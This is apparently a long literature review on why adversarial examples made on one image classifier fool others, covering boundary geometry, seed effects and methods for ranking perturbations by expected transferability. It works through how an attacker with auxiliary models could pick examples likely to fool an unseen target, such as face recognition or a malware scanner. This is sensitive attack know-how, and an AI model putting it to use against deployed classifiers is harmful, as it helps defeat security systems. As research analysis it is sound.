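Charles and colleagues trained 50 small neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines on MNIST, each on its own random 10,000 images. Any two training sets shared only about a sixth of their images on average. Adversarial examples made on one network still fooled the other networks far more often than random noise did, and the same was true among the support vector machines. Examples made on the networks also fooled the support vector machines, but examples made on the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did.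 Szegedy and colleagues had earlier trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, and those networks also shared many adversarial directions when the perturbations were large enough.

The smallest change to a training sample is to delete one point. For the linear classifier with the largest margin, points with αᵢ = 0 contribute nothing to w*, so deleting one of them leaves the boundary unchanged. Only the points nearest the boundary have αᵢ above zero, and deleting one of those can move it.

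How far the boundary moves when a training point is removed depends on where the next-nearest points are. With one negative training point at −1 on a line and two positive ones at 1 and 3, the boundary with the largest margin is at 0, halfway between −1 and 1. Removing the point at 1 moves the boundary to 1, halfway between −1 and 3. An input at 0.5 is then classified as negative instead of positive, although neither the input nor its neighbours' labels have changed. If the positive points were at 1 and 1.1 instead, removing the point at 1 would move the boundary by only 0.05.

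The deletion also makes transfer depend on which model the attack targets. An adversarial example made against the original model, moving an input from 3 to just below 0, fools both models, but one made against the retrained model can stop just below 1 and fool only that model. The same attack direction still works on both, and the first theorem guarantees a shared direction in any number of dimensions because both classifiers separate all the remaining points.

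If an experimenter deletes one image from a neural network's training set and retrains with a new seed, any movement of the decision boundary could come from the seed. To isolate the effect of the deleted image, the experimenter has to keep the random choices fixed or average over many training runs.

### A different distribution

Changing the training distribution can change which features are useful, which can move the boundary even if the network design and training method stay the same. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding CIFAR-10 around the features of an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values as for x, then gave the result x's label. Features that this network did not use should then no longer predict the label. As a control, they repeated the process with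 an ordinary network.

They trained new networks on both sets and attacked them with perturbations of limited length. The last two columns of the table give the share of ordinary test images that a network still labelled correctly under attack.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
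| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

After training on the original images, the network's boundary lay within 0.25 of almost every test image. After the same kind of training on images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network, the attack could not reach the boundary within that distance for nearly half of the test images. If the attack found the nearest boundary, no perturbation of length 0.25 from any surrogate could fool the network on those images, and the change in training data alone had made transfer impossible for them.

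Larger perturbations still fool the network trained on rebuilt images. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8/255, which can add up to a length of about 1.7, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attributed the gap to non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt images. The new data had moved the boundary away from many images, but not as far as adversarial training does.

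Changing the data distribution can also prevent transfer without making either model harder to fool. Tramèr and colleagues did this by adding two pixels to images, which stopped adversarial examples from transferring between a linear and a quadratic model.

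## 2021: the claim that only the boundaries matter

By 2021, boundaries, gradients and smoothness looked like competing explanations of transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended image classifiers, still lists similar boundaries and similar gradients as separate factors. Katzir and Elovici argued that only the boundaries matter, and that properties such as network design affect transfer because they shape the boundaries. Their argument deals with one adversarial example at a time.

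### The argument for a single example

Take an input x and an adversarial example x′ made from it on the surrogate f_S. The argument runs as follows:

1. Since x′ fools the surrogate, f_S(x′) ≠ f_S(x), so x and x′ lie on opposite sides of one of the surrogate's boundaries.
2. By definition, x′ transfers to the target f_T exactly when f_T(x′) ≠ f_T(x).
3. This happens exactly when x and x′ also lie on opposite sides of one of the target's boundaries, so the position of those boundaries relative to x and x′ decides whether x′ transfers.

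"Opposite sides" has to mean "in regions with different labels". A straight line from x to x′ could leave the target's "cat" region, cross a strip of "dog" and re-enter "cat". It would cross two boundaries, but the label would be the same at both ends, so x′ would not transfer.

Earlier explanations compared the boundaries of whole models. Katzir and Elovici agree that closely aligned boundaries make transfer more likely, but their claim doesn't require the models to be similar overall. Two models can differ almost everywhere and still both have a boundary between x and x′. They can also match almost everywhere but differ around x.

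A transfer rate therefore depends on the test images as well as the pair of models. If two models' boundaries coincide around half of all images and lie far apart around the other half, an experimenter could measure almost any rate by choosing different images.

### A claim that cannot fail

The conclusion follows from the definition of a label change, so it is true of any two classifiers, even ones that label each point by tossing a coin. No experiment could refute it, so no experiment can count as evidence for it.

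The claim also can't be used to predict transfer, because checking whether the target's boundary separates x from x′ requires the target's label at x′, and that label is the result of the transfer test.

The argument is still useful because it limits how transfer can be explained. Once x′ is fixed, the target's boundary alone determines the label the target gives it, regardless of which surrogate produced it. The surrogate's boundary determines whether x′ counts as adversarial, and otherwise matters only because it helped the attacker choose x′. So any other property of the models can affect transfer only by changing where x′ or the target's boundary lies.

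### Why transfer can work in one direction only

Flat boundaries at different distances from an input are enough to make transfer asymmetric, as in Demontis and colleagues' tests with two linear models. This answers Wu and colleagues' objection that similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. An example with two straight boundaries gives the exact condition. The input x is at the origin of a plane. Model A's boundary is at distance 1, and its nearest point is in the direction (1, 0). Model B's boundary is at distance 0.5, and its nearest point is in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

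First attack model A with a minimum-distance attack that overshoots by 5%. The step is (1.05, 0). To see how far it goes towards B's boundary, multiply it by B's direction:

1.05 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.63.

B's boundary is only 0.5 away, so the example made by attacking model A transfers. Attacking model B in the same way gives a step of length 0.525 that ends at (0.315, 0.42). This step moves 0.315 towards A's boundary, which is 1 away, so the example fails to transfer. Both attacks involve the same two boundaries but produce different points.

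For any two flat boundaries, let d_S and d_T be the distances from x to the surrogate's and the target's boundary, and let θ be the angle between the two shortest routes. If the attack multiplies the shortest step by k, here 1.05, the step has length k·d_S and covers k·d_S·cos θ of the distance to the target's boundary. The example transfers when

k · d_S · cos θ > d_T.

Swapping the models swaps d_S and d_T. For transfer in both directions, both inequalities must hold, and multiplying them gives k·cos θ > 1. With a 5% overshoot, θ must be less than about 18 degrees. At any larger angle, a minimum-distance example can transfer in at most one direction, however close the boundaries are to x.

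In a fixed-budget attack, the step length is ε instead of k·d_S. In the example, cos θ is 0.6, so a step of length ε computed on either model moves the input 0.6ε towards the other model's boundary.

| Step length ε | Distance covered towards the other boundary | A to B (needs 0.5) | B to A (needs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | fools B but not A | fails |
| 1.05 | 0.63 | transfers | fails |
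| 1.5 | 0.90 | transfers | fails |
| 2 | 1.20 | transfers | transfers |

Above a length of about 1.67, the asymmetry disappears. If the angle were 90 degrees, the asymmetry would remain at any length. Tramèr and colleagues described such a case in a thought experiment where two models learn from separate sets of input features. Examples made for one should not fool the other, but examples made on a third model that uses all the features should fool both. If the boundaries are flat, the shortest path to the third model's boundary could lie at 45 degrees to the shortest paths to the other two, so a long enough step along it would cross both of their boundaries.

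The example also shows that the usual measure of boundary similarity need not be symmetric. Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between two boundaries along a direction taken from the surrogate. Here the gap is 0.17 along A's direction, where B's boundary is at 0.83, and 1.17 along B's direction, where A's boundary is at 1.67.

This shows that boundary position can produce asymmetry, but not that it produced the asymmetry Wu and colleagues found. They compared success rates over thousands of photographs. If model A had the nearer boundary for half the photographs and model B for the other half, the two rates could be equal even if every example transferred in only one direction. For distance to explain a large gap in rates, one model's boundary must be nearer for most of the photographs. Wu and colleagues did not measure these distances.

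### Boundaries that bend

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested how close real boundaries are in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest step that changed the label a network assigned, then for the shortest such step perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. They found 50 directions for every image.

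The reported accuracies imply that, for an ordinary ResNet-50, the boundary was within a length of 0.25 in the first direction for 98 of the 100 images and in the tenth direction for 89. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the numbers were 12 and 0.

A single flat boundary could not give this result, because once the search has used the shortest route, every perpendicular direction runs parallel to the boundary. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so even nine flat boundaries would allow only nine directions. The search is approximate, and a first step slightly off the shortest route would let it find more directions even if the boundaries were flat. But Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature directly and found that the boundary bends both towards and away from the image.

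The single-angle formula can underestimate transfer, because a step almost perpendicular to the shortest route to the target's boundary may still reach a part of that boundary that curves towards the image. This may help explain why most of Liu and colleagues' large ImageNet perturbations transferred even though the models' gradients were almost perpendicular.

Paiton and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier count of shared adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues had constructed perpendicular perturbations and then clipped the pixel values to the allowed range. Clipping changed the perturbations' directions, and in a check on 100 MNIST images, no two perturbations were still exactly perpendicular. The figure of about 25 shared dimensions is therefore less certain than it seemed.

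### Gradients and smoothness as clues to position

Explanations based on gradients and smoothness are compatible with one based on boundary position. The target's gradient at x can be used to estimate where its boundary lies, as in Demontis and colleagues' formula, and smoothness limits the error in that estimate. If the estimate puts x′ past the boundary by more than this limit, the example is certain to fool the target. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a local guarantee of this kind for steps made on a surrogate.

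In the two-line example, suppose that the difference between model B's scores for the two labels changes by 1 per unit of distance at x. Based on the gradient at x, the step made on model A ends an estimated 0.13 past model B's boundary. This estimate can be wrong by up to 0.55β for a step as long as this one, so if β is above about 0.24, the gradient at x does not guarantee that the example transfers.

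*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) gives an example of a gradient that seems to match only locally. Its surrogate is a "student" network trained to imitate "teacher" networks. Single-step attacks on the student transferred especially well, but the advantage shrank when the attack took several steps. In plots around a picture of a cat, the region that the student labelled correctly was small and almost circular, while the teachers' regions were large and irregular. The paper concludes that the student had learned the right gradient direction near the picture but not the shape of the boundary farther out. The attack results fit this conclusion, but plots in one plane cannot establish it.

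The surrogate's gradients also influence where x′ ends up, which is a reason to qualify Katzir and Elovici's claim. Two surrogates with the same boundary can still lead a gradient attack to different points. For example, given an input (x₁, x₂), one surrogate's score for the correct label could be 1 − x₁ and the other's (1 − x₁)·e^(x₂). Since e^(x₂) is always positive, the two scores have the same sign everywhere, so both surrogates have model A's boundary, x₁ = 1.

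At the origin, however, an attack that follows the gradient of the first score moves in the direction (1, 0), and one that follows the gradient of the second moves in the direction (1, −1). In either case, a step of length 2 fools the surrogate. The first attack ends at (2, 0), which is 1.2 closer to model B's boundary than the origin, and it transfers. The second ends at about (1.41, −1.41), which is 0.28 farther from that boundary than the origin, and it does not transfer.

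The claim is therefore true by definition for a fixed x′, but it is too strong for the whole procedure of making and testing an example, because the surrogate's scores away from its boundary also matter. Examples made on a smoother surrogate can transfer better even if its boundary is in the same place. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that, of the surrogate properties it compared, smoothness and similarity to the target correlated most strongly with the success of transferred attacks.

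*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) similarly treats several of the supposedly rival explanations as different forms of misalignment between two models' internal geometry. Defenders can also try to create misalignment. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses flat boundaries to explain why a minimum-distance example made on one model is less likely to affect a second "detector" model when the two models' boundaries differ more.

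### Targeted transfer and the third class

The other objection to the boundary explanation was that two models often both mislabel an example but give it different wrong labels. This can happen with as few as three classes.

Suppose both models label a point "cat" if x₁ is below 1. Beyond that line, each model labels it "dog" if x₂ is above a threshold and "fox" if x₂ is below it. The threshold is −0.5 for the surrogate and 0.5 for the target. Moving an example from the origin to (1.05, 0) takes it out of the "cat" region in both models. The surrogate now labels it "dog" and the target labels it "fox", so the example transfers only in the non-targeted sense.

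Among examples that fool the surrogate, every targeted transfer is also a non-targeted one, so the targeted rate cannot exceed the non-targeted rate. Liu and colleagues found a large gap between the two rates when they sent adversarial images, each made with a chosen wrong label, to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. Of 100 images made on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to their true content, but only 2% received labels close to the chosen one. For 100 images made on four networks at once, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged the matches by eye because the service uses its own set of labels.

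They also plotted the region of a chosen label around one photograph, after attacking every network in their study except ResNet-101. In the plotted plane, the four attacked networks' regions for that label aligned well. ResNet-101's region had almost the same centre but was much smaller. Each region was closed, so a step could miss it by being too long or too short. Lengthening the step is therefore less reliable for improving targeted transfer than for improving non-targeted transfer.

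### Data, algorithm and chance

If the target's boundary determines whether x′ transfers, then transfer depends on whatever determines the boundary's position. Katzir and Elovici attribute that position to the training data, the learning algorithm and, for models such as neural networks, chance.

In their account, the training points act as anchors, and training often pushes the boundary away from them. As the number of input dimensions grows, the points become too sparse for this to work in every direction, which leaves room for what they call "cavities" in the boundary. The algorithm determines the boundary's overall shape, and the rest is random. They argue that where there are few data, training does little to change the network's random initial weights, so those weights alone determine the boundary there.

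How much chance affects the boundary depends on both the data and the algorithm. Suppose a one-dimensional training set has a negative point at −1 and a positive point at 1. Any threshold between them classifies both correctly. An algorithm that maximises the distance to the nearest point always puts the threshold at 0. An algorithm that starts from a random threshold and stops as soon as it makes no mistakes could leave the threshold anywhere in the gap. Adding a negative point at −0.1 and a positive one at 0.1 narrows the gap from 2 to 0.2, so chance can then move the threshold by at most 0.2.

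*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a similar interaction in trained models. "Superposition" means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Transfer between models trained with different seeds depended on how the features in the data were correlated. The mean transfer rate was 98% with correlations across all the features, 33% with correlations in pairs and 5% with none.

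Two steps in the argument about chance are weaker than they look. One is the assumption that the initial weights alone determine the boundary where there are no data. The same weights affect the boundary in different regions of input space, so changing a weight to fit the data in one place can move the boundary somewhere else. A linear classifier is the extreme case, since its training points determine the boundary everywhere, even far from any data.

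The other is the step from different weights to different boundaries. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* also proves that if one model's internal features are a rotated copy of another's, the best attack directions on the two models are identical. So random weights can lead to different boundaries, but how different they are has to be measured.

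Paiton and colleagues made one such measurement on MNIST networks trained with five seeds. Boundary distances varied less between seeds for a single image than between images for a single seed. But this compares only distances, and two boundaries can be equally far from an image in different directions. If both boundaries were flat and those directions differed by more than 18 degrees, a minimum-distance example with a 5% overshoot would not transfer between them.

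Katzir and Elovici conclude that small changes to the training process or the data set make boundaries unpredictable. Their experiments changed the initial weights and the target's learning algorithm but never the training data, so they argue for the claim about data without testing it. They also measured transfer and not the position of any boundary. When an example fools one target but not another, the targets' boundaries must differ somewhere near it. The difference could be tiny, because the attack placed every example very close to the surrogate's boundary.

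## 2021 to 2025: can the transfer of a single example be predicted?

If the target's decision boundaries determine whether an adversarial example fools it, an attacker can predict the outcome only by guessing where those boundaries lie. Katzir and Elovici concluded that such prediction is practically impossible without access to the target's parameters. They were concerned with attackers who have to succeed on the first attempt, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system. An average success rate over thousands of images is little help to such an attacker.

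Other researchers have adopted this conclusion. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), for example, cites it as showing that reliably predicting transfer to an unseen target is nearly impossible. The evidence comes from four experiments.

### The four experiments

All four experiments used a modified HopSkipJumpAttack, a minimum-distance attack. It begins with the image to be attacked and a second image from another class, and repeats three steps:

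1. Search along the straight line between the two images for the point where the surrogate's label changes.
2. Work out which way the boundary faces at that point.
3. Take a small step at right angles to the boundary, and use the new point in place of the second image.

The point moves closer to the original image with each round but stays beside the boundary. The standard version estimates the boundary's direction by querying the model many times. Katzir and Elovici calculated this direction from the surrogate's parameters, which is faster.

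In the first experiment, Katzir and Elovici assumed that the attacker knew everything about the target except its weights. They trained 101 convolutional networks on MNIST with the same design, training method and images, so that only the random initial weights differed. One network was the surrogate and the other 100 were targets. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images and recorded e, the share of the 100 targets that each example fooled.

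On average, an example fooled 8 of the 100 targets, and only 2 of them gave it the same wrong label as the surrogate. Averages varied greatly between images. Most images had low or negligible non-targeted rates, and very few had examples that fooled an average of 80 or more targets.

The second experiment repeated this with 101 VGG-19 networks and 100 images from CIFAR-10. Transfer was more common. An example fooled 36 targets on average, and 23 gave the surrogate's label. For some images, e varied widely among the 100 examples. Katzir and Elovici inferred that different perturbations of one image fool different sets of targets, which would make prediction harder still. But one set may contain the other. If one perturbation fools 40 targets and another fools those 40 and 30 more, the second is at least as good against every target, and the attacker only has to find out which perturbation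 is better.

In the third experiment, Katzir and Elovici used two VGG-19 networks as surrogates. For each example made on one, they made a matching example on the other, from the same image and with the same attack settings. The two examples had the same result 80% of the time for non-targeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer. Much of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target. When they excluded those, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. They concluded that an attacker cannot predict transfer by experimenting on a surrogate in a laboratory.

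The fourth experiment withheld the learning algorithm as well. The surrogate was again a convolutional network trained on MNIST, but the targets were 100 random forests. The average example fooled 74 of them, compared with 8 of the networks. Across examples, the correlation between the share of networks fooled and the share of forests fooled was only 0.24.

The table gives the average of e, its standard deviation over all examples, and the average of the standard deviations calculated separately for each image. All the figures are for non-targeted transfer. (The paper calls its comparison with the forests targeted, but the figure of 0.08 that it gives for the networks is the non-targeted one.)

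| Targets | Mean of e | Deviation, all examples | Deviation within an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 networks, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 100 networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 100 random forests, MNIST | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

### Low transfer beside the boundary

The choice of attack makes these rates hard to interpret. Suppose that along some line from an image, the boundaries of all 101 networks lie between 1.00 and 1.01 units away. A step of 1.02 along that line would fool every network, but an attack that stops just past the surrogate's boundary fools only the targets whose boundaries are nearer. If the line was chosen without regard to the surrogate, its boundary is as likely to be among the nearest as among the farthest, so the attack fools about half of the targets on average. A real attack looks for a line along which the surrogate's boundary is unusually close, so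 it fools fewer than half, and possibly none.

Average rates of 8% and 36% are therefore compatible with boundaries that nearly coincide or lie far apart. Katzir and Elovici could have distinguished the two cases by lengthening each perturbation a little and testing it again. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and the longer perturbations transferred far more often.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also found that transfer rises with perturbation size. It tested several large ImageNet networks, including two copies of Inception v3 that differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training images. Of the attacks it compared, the single-step fast gradient sign method produced the most transferable examples.

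Katzir and Elovici do not report the size of their perturbations, so we cannot tell how much farther the examples would have had to go. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* treats this distance as the main question. It compares the distortion a transferred attack needs with what two other attacks need on the same target, one with full access to the target and one that can only query it. With a badly chosen surrogate, the transferred attack can do worse than the query-only attack. This partly supports Katzir and Elovici's view that the threat has been exaggerated, although for a different reason.

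### Gaps in the third and fourth experiments

The 27% agreement in the third experiment understates how much an attacker could learn from a second surrogate. Katzir and Elovici excluded the cases in which both examples failed everywhere, but in those cases one example's failure correctly predicted the other's. Such predictions are valuable to an attacker who fears failure because they show which examples to discard.

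The experiment also compared two different perturbations, one made on each surrogate. An attacker would learn more by testing a single example on a second model, which the experiment did not do.

The agreement figures of 80% and 27% are also hard to reconcile with the second experiment. They imply that neither example fooled a target in about 73% of cases, because 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 is about 0.80. The average transfer rate was therefore at most 27%, whereas the same network design and data set gave 36% in the second experiment. Some of the gap may be chance, because the images were a new random selection of 100, but Katzir and Elovici do not discuss it.

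Katzir and Elovici's experiment with random forests lacks a control for how often random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations changes the forests' labels. Demontis and colleagues found that forests can be sensitive to tiny pixel changes. If noise alone often changes the labels here, much of the 74% has little to do with the surrogate. The paper also doesn't report the accuracy of any of its models.

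Because the correlation is only 0.24, an attacker who tests examples only on networks learns little about whether they will transfer to forests. Transfer to forests may still be predictable, because the attacker could train some forests and test the examples on those too.

### What the spread between examples implies

If some adversarial examples fool nearly every target and others fool almost none, an attacker who can tell which is which can predict transfer well. Katzir and Elovici instead interpret the large differences between images as a sign that transfer is erratic. Their published figures are enough to estimate how accurate such an attacker's predictions could be, although they do not make this calculation.

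Each test of one example on one target has the result 1 (fooled) or 0 (not fooled). If a share p of all tests succeed, the variance of the results is p(1 − p). This variance has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of e + average of e(1 − e).

The variance of e comes from differences between examples. The other part of the total variance comes from differences between targets tested on the same example. This part is largest when every example fools half of the targets, and zero when every example fools all of them or none.

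For the MNIST networks, p(1 − p) is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The standard deviation of e is 0.18, so its variance is 0.0324, or about 44% of the total. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the same calculation gives 0.2025 out of 0.2304, or about 88%.

The figures also show how much an attacker would gain by first testing an example on one extra model. Among examples that fool one randomly chosen target, the share that also fools a second is the average of e² divided by the average of e, with a small correction because the two targets must be different.

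| Targets | Variance due to the example | Success rate, untested example | Success rate after fooling one other target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, MNIST | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| Networks, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 36% | 92% |
| Random forests, MNIST | 71% | 74% | 92% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker could train one more VGG-19 with a new seed and keep only the adversarial examples that fool it. The attacker would expect those examples to fool an unseen target 92% of the time. This method predicts transfer to a particular target without access to its parameters, even when the examples come from a minimum-distance attack. On MNIST, the same test would make success six times as likely, but the success rate would still be slightly below 50%.

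By this measure, transfer to the forests is also easier to predict than transfer to the MNIST networks. Among examples tested on forests, e varied more, and that variation allows an attacker to separate good examples from bad ones. Katzir and Elovici had concluded from the same variation that transfer to the forests was harder to predict.

All of this assumes that the deviations of 0.18, 0.45 and 0.37 describe the per-example shares, as the paper's definitions indicate. They cannot be deviations of the individual results, which would be 0.27, 0.48 and 0.44. But the CIFAR-10 figure seems to conflict with Katzir and Elovici's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare on that dataset. With a mean of 0.36 and a deviation of 0.45, at least about a fifth of the examples must have fooled 80 or more of the 100 targets. This is consistent with the remark if "perfect" means fooling all 100. In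 discussing MNIST, however, Katzir and Elovici used the word for image averages of 0.8 or more, and transfer that high should not have been rare on CIFAR-10. The paper does not list the values for individual examples, which would settle the question.

### Ranking examples by expected transfer

A year later, Elovici helped to develop a method for predicting which examples will transfer. Levy, Elovici and Mirsky (2022), in *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that the attacker does not know the target. They treated it as a random draw from F, the set of all models that fit what the attacker does know, such as the kind of data it was trained on. The expected transferability of an example x′ with true label y is the probability that it fools a model drawn from this set:

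S(x′) = probability that f(x′) ≠ y, for a random f in F.

S is the same idea as e, except that e is a share of 100 actual targets. The attacker can't test an example on every possible model, so Levy and colleagues estimate S with a few auxiliary models. They make the examples on one surrogate, test them on the auxiliary models, and sort them from most to least likely to transfer. Each auxiliary model's boundary is one sample of where the target's boundary might lie.

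Counting how many auxiliary models an example fools is a crude score. With three models it can take only four values, and a large number of examples will tie at the top. Levy and colleagues therefore use the models' confidence in the true label, a number between 0 and 1:

score = average over the auxiliary models of (1 − confidence in y).

Suppose two examples fool all three models. If the models' confidences in the true label are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for the first and 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 for the second, the scores are 0.90 and 0.65. The first example ranks higher because the models assign lower confidence to the true label, which suggests that it lies farther past their boundaries.

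Levy and colleagues ran the closest test of Katzir and Elovici's claim, using ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in the same way except for their random initial weights. One network was the surrogate, three were used to rank the examples, and the other six were the targets. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. In a trial with a budget of only 1/255 per pixel value, 98% of the examples fooled the surrogate and about 20% fooled a target of the same design. In the main experiment, an attacker had about a 20% chance of success without ranking, but was almost certain to succeed when using only a handful of the highest-ranked examples.

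A new seed therefore made the average example unreliable, but some examples remained reliable. This test differs from Katzir and Elovici's because PGD can go well past the surrogate's boundary. The success of ranking here does not show that it would work as well for minimum-distance examples, although the calculation above suggests that it might on CIFAR-10.

### When the attacker does not know the design

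Levy, Amit and colleagues extended the method to targets of unknown design in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022; journal version 2024), an expanded version of the earlier study. They used five kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The three auxiliary models had different designs from the target, except that they could include a Vision Transformer of a different size when the target was a Vision Transformer.

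Each data set had 25 combinations of surrogate and target, including five in which both models had the same design. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among these combinations for PGD examples. Before the attack, the researchers removed any image that was already misclassified.

| Data set | All examples | Top-ranked 20% | Top-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.6–60.2% | 74.8–98.4% | 93.4–100% |
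| Chest X-rays | 22.2–99.2% | 64.5–100% | 88.5–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.5–76.9% | 27.7–97.1% | 61.4–99.4% |
| Road signs | 1.0–75.3% | 4.8–93.5% | 15.0–100% |

On ImageNet, adversarial examples made on a DenseNet-121 fooled a Swin transformer 20.2% of the time without ranking, and the rate rose to 94.8% for the top-ranked 5%. Models with very different designs evidently have decision boundaries in similar enough positions that, at least for some images, results from three models can be used to predict what a fourth will do.

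Ranking cannot help much when hardly any examples transfer. On the road signs, examples made on the four other designs fooled a Vision Transformer only 1.0 to 1.7% of the time. Even with a perfect ranking, the top 5% would have succeeded only 20 to 33% of the time, and with the actual ranking they succeeded 15 to 20% of the time. Levy and colleagues suggest that the road-sign collection, with about 3,000 images in 58 classes, was too small for the models to develop similar loss surfaces.

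They also tried to rank images with the surrogate alone, by its confidence in the unperturbed image or by how much random noise changed that confidence. Across the four data sets, these rankings were useful in only 45 of the 100 combinations, and then only for choosing a single example. A surrogate's behaviour gives little information about where other models' boundaries lie, so an attacker who has only one model is in much the same position that Katzir and Elovici described.

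Levy and colleagues did not check how often random noise would have fooled the targets on the top-ranked images. Some of those images may lie so close to every model's boundary that almost any perturbation would fool the models. The ranking would still be useful to an attacker, but it would partly identify vulnerable images rather than especially transferable perturbations.

### Choosing an image or choosing a perturbation

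An attacker trying to get malware past a virus scanner may be able to choose among many programs, but someone trying to fool face recognition at an airport has to use their own face and can choose only the perturbation. Katzir and Elovici's figures suggest that the choice of perturbation matters much less than the choice of image. If the deviations within images were all close to the average for their dataset, differences between perturbations of the same image would account for about 1% of the variance of e on MNIST (0.02² out of 0.18²) and 18% on CIFAR-10. The true shares may be higher, because averaging the deviations before squaring them underestimates the variance within images.

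*Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also found that transfer depends on the input. For each image, it counted the attacks whose examples fooled the target regardless of which surrogate was used to generate them, and used this count to measure the image's sensitivity.

In the first version of their study, Levy and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test whether their ranking could help an attacker who can't change the image choose a perturbation. They made five perturbations of each test image on one ResNet-18 and ranked them. The top-ranked perturbation fooled other ResNet-18s 89% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a randomly chosen one. At least one of the five worked in 94.6% of cases, so ranking achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

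The expanded version used more than 20 perturbations per image and also found that choosing among perturbations helps less than choosing among images. It reports much higher success rates when the attacker can do both, but the top 5% in that test was only five images per combination, so a single failure changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

### The average target and the actual one

Expected transferability is an average over possible targets, but the attacker faces only one. If an example fools half of all possible targets, an attacker who knows this still can't predict the result better than a coin toss. If it fools 99%, an attacker who predicts success will be wrong about one target in a hundred. The average therefore reliably predicts the individual result only for examples that fool nearly all targets or nearly none. Ranking works because some examples are of this kind and the attacker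 can look for them.

Testing an example on auxiliary models provides limited certainty that it will transfer. An example that fools only 37% of possible targets has a 5% chance of fooling three auxiliary models in a row, so an attacker who tests thousands of examples will find some that passed by luck. With no other information, the attacker would need an example to fool all of 299 randomly drawn models to be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of possible targets. According to Levy and colleagues, training one ResNet-50 on ImageNet can take up to four days on common hardware, so training 299 could occupy one such machine for more than three years.

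In practice, fewer models may be enough. Levy and colleagues measured success on targets that had no part in the ranking, so their rates already include lucky examples, and the rate for the top 5% on ImageNet was still above 93%. The auxiliary models should also be as independent as possible. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), a theoretical study of attacks on several surrogates at once, likewise treats surrogates and target as draws from one distribution. Its bound on the gap between an example's effect on the surrogates and its effect on the whole distribution tightens as the number of surrogates grows and as they depend less on one another.

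Adding auxiliary models does not help if they come from the wrong set. In the first version of the study, Levy and colleagues had the target compress each CIFAR-10 image as a JPEG file before classifying it. The success rate of a randomly chosen perturbation fell from 81.1% to 35.4%, and the ranking, which did not allow for compression, raised it only to 35.7%. When the attacker knew about the compression and applied it before testing the examples, the rate rose to 52.4%, out of a possible 63.4%. Katzir and Elovici's fourth experiment illustrates the same difficulty, since results on networks were a poor guide to results on forests. Arakelyan (2024), in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, studies the attacker's knowledge by building substitute models for many combinations of facts that an attacker might know about the target.

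Whether Katzir and Elovici were right depends on how much certainty "predict" requires. They say that even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable to the person at the airport, who needs absolute certainty. By that standard they are right, but they hardly needed experiments to show it, because no test on other models can guarantee how an unseen one will behave. If prediction means doing much better than the average rate, their own CIFAR-10 figures and the ranking experiments contradict them. Ranking may be enough for an attacker who would accept a 5% risk, can choose among thousands of images and has a good idea of how the target was trained, but probably not for one who has a single image and knows little about the target.

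Katzir and Elovici go further in their closing sentence and say that transfer is not much of a threat to real-world systems in general, but this does not follow for attackers who can try repeatedly. If an attacker made examples from ten different images, each with the 8% chance of success found on MNIST, at least one would succeed 57% of the time, assuming the results were independent.

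## 2021 to 2026: how far a new seed moves the boundary

Transfer rates only indirectly show how far a new seed moves a decision boundary, because they also depend on how far past the surrogate's boundary the attack goes. From 2021, researchers more directly compared networks trained with different seeds by counting the inputs on which two networks disagree, mapping slices of the decision regions and measuring boundary distances in many directions. The seed looks important in some of the results and almost irrelevant in others, mainly because the studies measure different things.

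### Disagreement on ordinary images

The simplest comparison needs no attack. Churn is the share of inputs that two runs of the same training recipe label differently:

churn = Pr(f_A(x) ≠ f_B(x)).

Churn is the share of inputs that fall between the two runs' decision boundaries. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this for two classes.

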